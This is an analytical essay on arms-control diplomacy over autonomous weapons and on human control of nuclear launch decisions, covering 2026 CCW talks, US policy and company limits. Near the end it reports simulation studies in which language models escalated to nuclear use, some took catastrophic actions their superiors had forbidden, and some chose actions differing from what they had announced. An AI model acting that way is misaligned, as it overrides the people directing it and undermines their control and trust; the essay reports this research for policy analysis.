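In October the question went to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and where each state has one vote and none has a veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a resolution that called on states to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly's resolution of the previous year had only asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

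Neither resolution is legally binding, and the 163 states are not all committed to a treaty. At the review conference a month later, campaigners counted somewhat more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. The number was lower partly because the CCW has only 128 parties, while the General Assembly has 193 members, and probably also because "instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording of the group's next mandate was cut back. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the account gives a specific sequence of changes.

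| When | What the draft told the group to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
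| About 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiations".

Under the final mandate, the expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 on how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and on other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the result should take, which could still be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a treaty was "still open", Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

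For the pro-treaty side, losing the verb in the autonomous weapons group's mandate probably matters less than losing the word "protocol" and the reference to prohibitions. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it had a treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the autonomous weapons group may spend much of its two years arguing about what it is supposed to produce. Because the group works by consensus, any party can still refuse a binding result in 2028.

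### What the opponents of a treaty want

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts that people should control them but wants each state to decide how.

The second half of this is hard to reconcile with the first. States are free to choose how much control a weapon needs only if existing law has not already settled the question, and in that case there is something for a treaty to settle.

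The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding rules, but for more practical reasons. Its delegate praised the September text and said that the experts had run out of time on hard questions, such as when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. The United States wanted several more years, with subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges in which states explain how they apply the law. These steps could help the group write a good text, but they could also keep it from ever finishing one, and it had already been at work for nine years.

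Israel joined the two in opposing binding rules in November. In earlier rounds it had argued that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons may help armies obey that law. It also makes the Harpy and depends on Iron Dome, so a badly drafted treaty could harm it more than most states.

India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". A country with hostile neighbours may indeed need a weapon that others can do without. Türkiye said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, but China supported new rules within the CCW as long as everyone accepts them.

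Singapore made the best argument for patience. It would like binding rules eventually, but thinks a treaty would have little effect without the states that build and use the weapons.

### What its supporters want

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its membership. By November, around 100 states favoured binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail.

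Austria argued that, without common rules, each government would interpret the law in its own way and the law would come to mean very little. It added that another round of discussion would not resolve what the last one had left open. Mexico and Brazil also refused to simply renew the old mandate. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules, which might be the most the CCW can deliver.

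Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted to go faster. In a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026), they called for a treaty within one year, before armies come to rely on the weapons. Armies seldom give up a weapon that has proved useful, and events in Ukraine suggest that autonomous weapons are already proving useful. But their usefulness also makes a treaty harder to get, since the armies with the most experience of these weapons now have the most to lose from it.

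### Should supporters leave the CCW?

A group of states could write a treaty outside the CCW and adopt it by vote. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only weak limits, and to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons must now do the same. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as a possible forum.

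The mine ban is the best evidence both for and against a treaty that major military powers refuse to join. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, yet more than 160 states did, and the trade in mines nearly disappeared. Then in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave because they feared an invasion by Russia, which the treaty did not bind. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put these states in the same position, probably sooner.

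Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines. Anyone who digs up a mine can photograph it as evidence, but the owner of an autonomous drone can claim that somebody was steering it.

South Africa wants a treaty but warned that moving the talks out of the CCW would create rival forums and deepen the divisions. That worry is fair, though the threat to leave has some value as long as nobody has carried it out. Russia insists that discussing the matter anywhere else would be "counterproductive", which suggests that it would rather keep the talks in a forum where it holds a veto than be left out of one without that power. Supporters of a treaty could begin drafting outside the CCW now and offer to bring the text back if the group makes progress by 2028.

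A treaty among willing states would still do some good without the major powers, although it would not have stopped the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia. It would bind any member that exports components or buys finished weapons, and give courts and parliaments in those countries a definite rule to apply.

### American policy under Directive 3000.09

With no treaty expected soon, national rules matter most. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

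What it does require, for most weapons that select and attack targets alone, is permission from senior officials at two points:

- **Before development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research.

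Some weapons need no such permission, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking incoming objects, and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for any weapon, but not the legal review.

Three officials can therefore approve a weapon that targets people at L5, and one official can waive their review. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default, the same exception would need the agreement of other states. The American procedure is still better than none, because it requires realistic testing and makes named people sign, which helps with the problem of responsibility. A December 2024 law also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the weapons it has approved and deployed.

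Since then, the pressure has been towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts let the military use the technology for any lawful purpose. The targeting doctrine that foresees completely autonomous systems followed in April.

### Limits set by AI companies

Hegseth's order conflicted with the terms on which companies sell their models. Some companies had already loosened their terms. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons after its staff protested against its work on Project Maven, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024.

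Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the weapons limit in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He objected that current models were not reliable enough, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them so. He did not call the weapons wrong in themselves, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. His argument is close to Tamburrini's 2016 argument for a moratorium, and has the same weakness, since neither would apply once the machines were good enough.

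The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude in that way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

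The government's argument about who should decide has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people has strong reason not to sell it for that purpose. A brake manufacturer would be in trouble if it sold brakes it believed would kill people.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Under the wording it published, the military will not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition may exclude very little, because the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment but lets officials approve weapons that nobody supervises. OpenAI answered that the contract locks in the policy as it stood at signing, and that its models run only in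 data centres, not aboard weapons. The second safeguard is limited, because software in a data centre can select a target for a drone that still has a communications link.

None of these terms affects a weapon like the V2U, which apparently needs only much simpler software. Limits set by companies matter more for systems that plan attacks and assess evidence, but an army that one supplier turns away can usually find another.

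### Amoroso and Tamburrini's treaty

In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini outlined a possible treaty, which could be a sixth protocol to the CCW or a separate convention. It would open with a general duty to keep every weapon system under meaningful human control. Three parts would then specify what this duty requires, and transparency obligations would help states check on one another.

They expect **control in use** to be the hardest part to agree on. It would contain the strict default and the list of exceptions. The September elements contain roughly the same general duty but nothing like the five levels. A government reading the elements cannot tell whether a loitering weapon needs a person to choose each target or only to launch it.

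**Control by design** would cover the displays and explanations that operators need. The two texts differ most here, because the experts struck out both explainability and the references to design.

The third part would be **training** in how the weapons fail. This duty would fit naturally among the September text's measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and few governments would have a reason to resist it.

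The transparency obligations would include verification and a duty to justify exceptions. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges is a much weaker version of these obligations. It could build some trust, but a state would presumably describe only the practices it was proud of.

Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that their exceptions would persuade the military powers to accept strict rules for other autonomous weapons, since they could keep Iron Dome and Phalanx. The 2026 talks give little reason to think this would work. Russia objected to any prohibitions or restrictions, so better exceptions are unlikely to have changed its position. They might do more to persuade the United States or Israel, whose concerns are partly about particular weapons.

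### Why national weapons reviews are not enough

During the talks, Switzerland proposed a less ambitious plan, which many military powers liked. Each state would carefully review its own new weapons and make sure they complied with existing law. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already do this.

In a review, a government's own lawyers and engineers can see classified test results that no foreign inspector will see, and they can stop a bad weapon before anyone uses it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that applying something like the American directive in every state's reviews "would go a long way" towards meaningful control.

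They object that nothing keeps the standard fixed. Two states can review the same drone and reach opposite results because their criteria differ. The same weapon may also fail an American review today and pass a later one because officials have changed the policy. Sharing best practices does not solve this, since a state can listen and carry on as before. The argument dates from 2021, and the events of early 2026 have strengthened it by showing how quickly an administration can turn against limits it finds inconvenient.

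The September text includes legal reviews, but Türkiye recorded that each state will conduct them according to its own obligations. Amoroso and Tamburrini had already described this weakness. The experts also failed to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review, and France and the United States both listed this question as unresolved.

For autonomous weapons, the most important question may be whether a software update counts as a modification that requires a new legal review. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that recognises tanks, and a month later a technician loads an update that adds petrol stations to its list of targets. The hardware is unchanged, but the drone is in practice a different weapon. Unless the rules treat the update as a modification, no lawyer has to review it.

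## Who may decide to use nuclear weapons: commitments and their limits

Governments that cannot agree on a rule for drones make similar statements that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said this or endorsed the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Its list omits North Korea and Israel. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

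| State | Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, in all cases |
| Britain | AI strategy of June 2022 | The weapons, through "human political control" at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and Britain, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
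| China | Understanding with the US, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report of 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | Statement of February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the UN | Decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle it urges others to endorse |

China's commitment dates from a meeting in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It matters because the two countries are rivals and China says little about its nuclear forces. But it was an understanding between two leaders, and Biden left office two months later. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

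The American, British and French pledge is wider because it includes "informing" the decision. Congress used narrower wording in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear orders. This statement of policy carries no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying funds to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

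Russia told the UN in 2024 that it opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That is true, but the phrase "a decisive role" is no clearer.

### The General Assembly and the treaty review

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

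The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

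In its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeated the three countries' own pledge. Australia voted in favour but also wanted more about the benefits, so the complaint was not just an excuse, but it was a weak reason for the three to vote against a principle they had already accepted.

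Russia's reasons were more substantial. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, its delegate called the initiative premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control. Russia also wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, within wider talks on strategic stability. Its wish for definitions is reasonable, but states are unlikely to agree on any if work cannot start until definitions exist.

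According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the three Western powers. Pakistan thought the resolution missed risks outside nuclear command and ignored differences in how states run their systems. RSIS suspects that the opponents wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their conduct. That seems likely, since a state can reinterpret its own pledge more easily than one that 118 others have written.

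The United States also objected to UN work on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against a broader resolution it had supported a year earlier, arguing that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. It also called any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*.

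The next opportunity was the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Early drafts of the final document mentioned AI in nuclear command. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia opposed the passage, which was later removed.

The conference then failed to agree on any document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. AI was not the main obstacle. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran may never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it.

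### What the leader sees before deciding

Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, thinks the pledges are useful but do not go far enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he imagines a chain of command in which the national leader is the only person. Software processes the satellite and radar data, identifies an apparent attack and sends the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human still makes the decision, but with no information except the software's output.

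The word "informing" in the Western pledge might rule this out, or it might allow an officer to read the software's conclusion aloud to the president. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) held confidential dialogues with experts from the five treaty-recognised nuclear powers. All five governments stressed human oversight, but she could not establish how far they meant the same thing by it.

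Lin offers five principles:

- People remain the most important element of nuclear command.
- The risk of using AI depends on the rest of a country's nuclear posture. A country without missile silos, for example, has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false.
- Agreements to limit nuclear uses of AI are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
- Each country can still restrain itself.
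- AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to vet the people who handle the weapons.

For the fourth principle, Lin considers a use of AI less risky when mistakes have minor consequences, similar commercial systems exist, and people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI and the damage can be limited when the AI fails. Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, while recommending a nuclear strike fails nearly all of them.

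His example of the American false alarm of 1979 is less convincing. He argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic training tape imitates every sensor. But the real sensors showed nothing that day, so he is right only about a program that received its data after the tape had entered the system.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, worries more about AI outside the nuclear command system than inside it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he argues that a leader may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. For example, a language model might summarise intercepted messages, another program forecast what the enemy will do, and a third rank the possible responses. None of these programs is part of nuclear command, so a pledge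 about nuclear command may not cover them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, and an alarming report is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is. Three independent reports raise the chance to 91%. If all three repeat one model's misreading of the same message, they provide only as much evidence as one report, and the chance is 9%. A president who does not know where the reports came from cannot tell these situations apart.

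Shanahan therefore wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort and help a president ask the right question. He also argues that machines cannot replicate deductive reasoning, but they now do it very well, so this is no longer a good reason to keep them out. His point about hidden influence may matter more as the models improve, because staff will use them more and check them less.

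It is unclear how far nuclear states have already brought AI into command and early warning. Shanahan saw no evidence that any of them intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Yet he quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop said that AI was already used in early warning, but they counted older, rule-based programs as AI.

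### Could anyone check?

A promise about nuclear launch software is as hard to verify as one about drone software. Even an on-site inspector would have to read the program actually running on the computer, and Lin thinks a determined state could easily disguise the program's purpose. No nuclear power would let a rival read its launch software, since the rival might find a way to disable it.

Verification matters more for some promises than for others. A government that secretly automates its launch decision gains fairly little, because it risks an accidental war and a threat deters only those who know about it. But a government that secretly uses AI to find enemy submarines or speed up its warnings gains an advantage whether or not anyone knows. So the promise that states have made, to keep the launch decision under human control, needs verification least.

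### Perimeter and the case for an automatic response

The argument that secrecy defeats the purpose has an awkward exception. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, and told nobody outside. As the journalist David Hoffman and others have reconstructed it, Perimeter worked like this:

1. Leaders who feared an attack switched the system on.
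2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers, but apparently decided against it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. It is not publicly known how much of the system is automatic today.

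Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders as well as to punish an attacker. Leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war have a strong reason to launch on the first warning. If they trust that others will retaliate, they can wait to see whether the warning is true. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on these grounds. The argument is good, but it depends on the system waiting for actual explosions.

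Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, made a riskier proposal in their 2019 article *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose a response from plans the president had already approved, and direct the forces. If the system acted on detection alone, a false alarm could start a war. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision, so he either overlooked this article or did not consider it serious.

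The deterrence argument for the proposal has some support. In 2025, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested it on British members of parliament and the British public, using an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Nuclear threats that relied on an automatic launch system could seem more credible than threats that left the choice to a person, who might lose their nerve at the last moment. The automatic threats could also make people more willing to back down.

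An automatic threat is more frightening because nobody can stop it, but this also means nobody can stop a mistaken launch. The United States has safer ways to ensure retaliation without letting a machine decide anything, since its submarines can fire after an attack and a president can arrange for surviving commanders to take over. The case for automation is stronger for a country with few missiles, no submarines and leaders who live close to the enemy, which is worrying because such a country may also have the least reliable sensors.

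Perimeter also shows a gap in the pledges. With officers in its bunker, it keeps a human in the loop, but that human could be a junior officer who has lost contact with everyone else and whose only evidence that the country is under attack comes from the system.

### Language models in simulated crises

No one has announced plans to let a language model launch missiles. But researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries, and the results are relevant to what the models might recommend as advisers.

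In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models of the time in a game. In each run, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The worst, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, once wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify a nuclear strike.

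Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have not been clearly more peaceful. Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in 2025 and found that better reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic actions. Some models took such actions even though their superiors had forbidden them. A pledge that a person must authorise a launch is no use if the software can act without permission. Physical barriers, such as a key that only a person can turn, are safer than instructing the software not to launch.

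In the most detailed study, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

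At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's country were rare. No model surrendered or gave way, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached, and a real nuclear crisis would have deadlines too.

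The 95% comes from a game, so it does not estimate the chance that a government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. The models had only the information the game provided, and their training data presumably included many stories and strategy books in which crises escalate. Payne's design also made a nuclear strike one more step on an escalation ladder, and few real leaders would see it that way. People also behave differently in games, so the study would be more informative if human players had gone through the same 21 crises.

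In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how 214 national security experts and some older models responded to a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many things but differed significantly on particular actions. Simulations can therefore reveal tendencies that testers should look for, such as the effect of a deadline, but they cannot establish that a model is safe. A model that behaved well in a thousand games might still behave badly in a crisis unlike any of them.

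### Why the nuclear promise is easier to make

| | Nuclear weapons | Conventional autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use them, and for some states the steps around it | Selecting and attacking targets |
| Strictness | A person authorises every use | "Control and human judgment", which on some readings ends at launch |
| Legal force of the specific rule | None internationally | None so far |
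| Main reasons | Accidental war and its scale | Unlawful killing, responsibility and dignity |

The nuclear rule is stricter, but states give up little by accepting it. Leaders have always wanted to control these weapons personally, partly out of fear of their own generals, so they are promising what they already do. Human control is also easier to keep over a single nuclear launch than over an army's attacks, which may hit thousands of targets a day under heavy jamming. And states have more reason to avoid a mistaken nuclear launch than a mistaken drone strike, because the launch is likely to bring about their own destruction.

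The states that resist a conventional rule are therefore being consistent. Russia told the UN that a resolution on autonomous weapons pursued an "unacceptable goal" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). A rule on such weapons would limit what Russia does every day in Ukraine, while a rule against automatic nuclear launch would probably not change its conduct.

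Nuclear powers do not necessarily welcome nuclear rules, however. France and Britain accept the principle for nuclear weapons as long as they write it themselves, but they voted against the Assembly's resolution on nuclear command. They did not vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 164 votes to 6.

### A human decision that may be unlawful

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to catch a weapon's errors, answer for its attacks and make the moral decisions. The first role fits nuclear weapons well. People have caught false alarms before, and they can do so again if they have information that did not come from the software that raised the alarm.

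The second fits less well. Everyone would know which president gave the order, but it is hard to imagine a court trying that president after a nuclear war. Responsibility would have to deter leaders and officers beforehand, by making them afraid to do something they could never justify.

The third role raises a deeper problem, because the International Court of Justice has advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. A strike that would unlawfully kill a million civilians does not become acceptable because a person thought about it first. Zimbabwe (2025) made this point when it explained that it voted for the resolution "not as a license" for any use of the weapons.

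Human control is still worth having, because a person can refuse. Officers must check and carry out a US president's order to launch nuclear missiles, and in 2017 the head of US Strategic Command said publicly that he would not carry out an illegal one. A machine that carried out the president's orders automatically would remove those officers, and with them the chance of refusal, even though a human had made the decision. That is a good reason for pledges to cover carrying out a launch order as well as authorising it.

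### Does AI strengthen the case for disarmament?

Tamburrini supports the rule that only people may authorise a nuclear strike, but does not think it is enough. He concludes that hacking, unreliable warnings and the tracking of submarines together provide "new significant motives" for non-proliferation and disarmament. He argues that deterrence relies on leaders receiving accurate information and on forces surviving an attack, and that AI threatens both.

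People who accept deterrence can agree about the dangers but draw a different conclusion. France, Britain and the United States hold that nuclear weapons should serve only to deter aggression and prevent war. If AI makes early warning less reliable, a government can keep AI out of its warning systems, or stop planning to launch before the first explosion. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposes a narrower remedy than disarmament. All nine nuclear-armed states would stop adding neural networks to critical command systems until engineers can explain and correct the networks' errors.

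A rough calculation with invented figures, since nobody knows the real ones, shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 per year and such a war would kill 500 million people, an average of 500,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that disarmament would remove this danger but make a conventional war between great powers more likely, and that such a war would kill 50 million. Disarmament would then save lives on average if it added less than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a conventional war. If AI doubled the nuclear risk, that limit would rise to 2 points. This could change the mind of someone who expected disarmament to add 1.5 points, but not of someone who expected it to add 5.

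Restraint at home also leaves some danger, because a country cannot stop its rivals from using AI to hack its command systems or track its submarines. Lin doubts that agreements can stop them either, since nobody can verify limits on software. This supports Tamburrini, perhaps more than Lin intended, because if AI makes large arsenals more dangerous, it is easier to limit the arsenals than the AI. Inspectors have counted missiles and bombers for decades. Counting is much less reliable for the last few warheads, which a state could hide in a warehouse, so the argument supports deep cuts better than complete disarmament. Small arsenals could also be more vulnerable, because AI could track a handful of submarines more easily than a large fleet.
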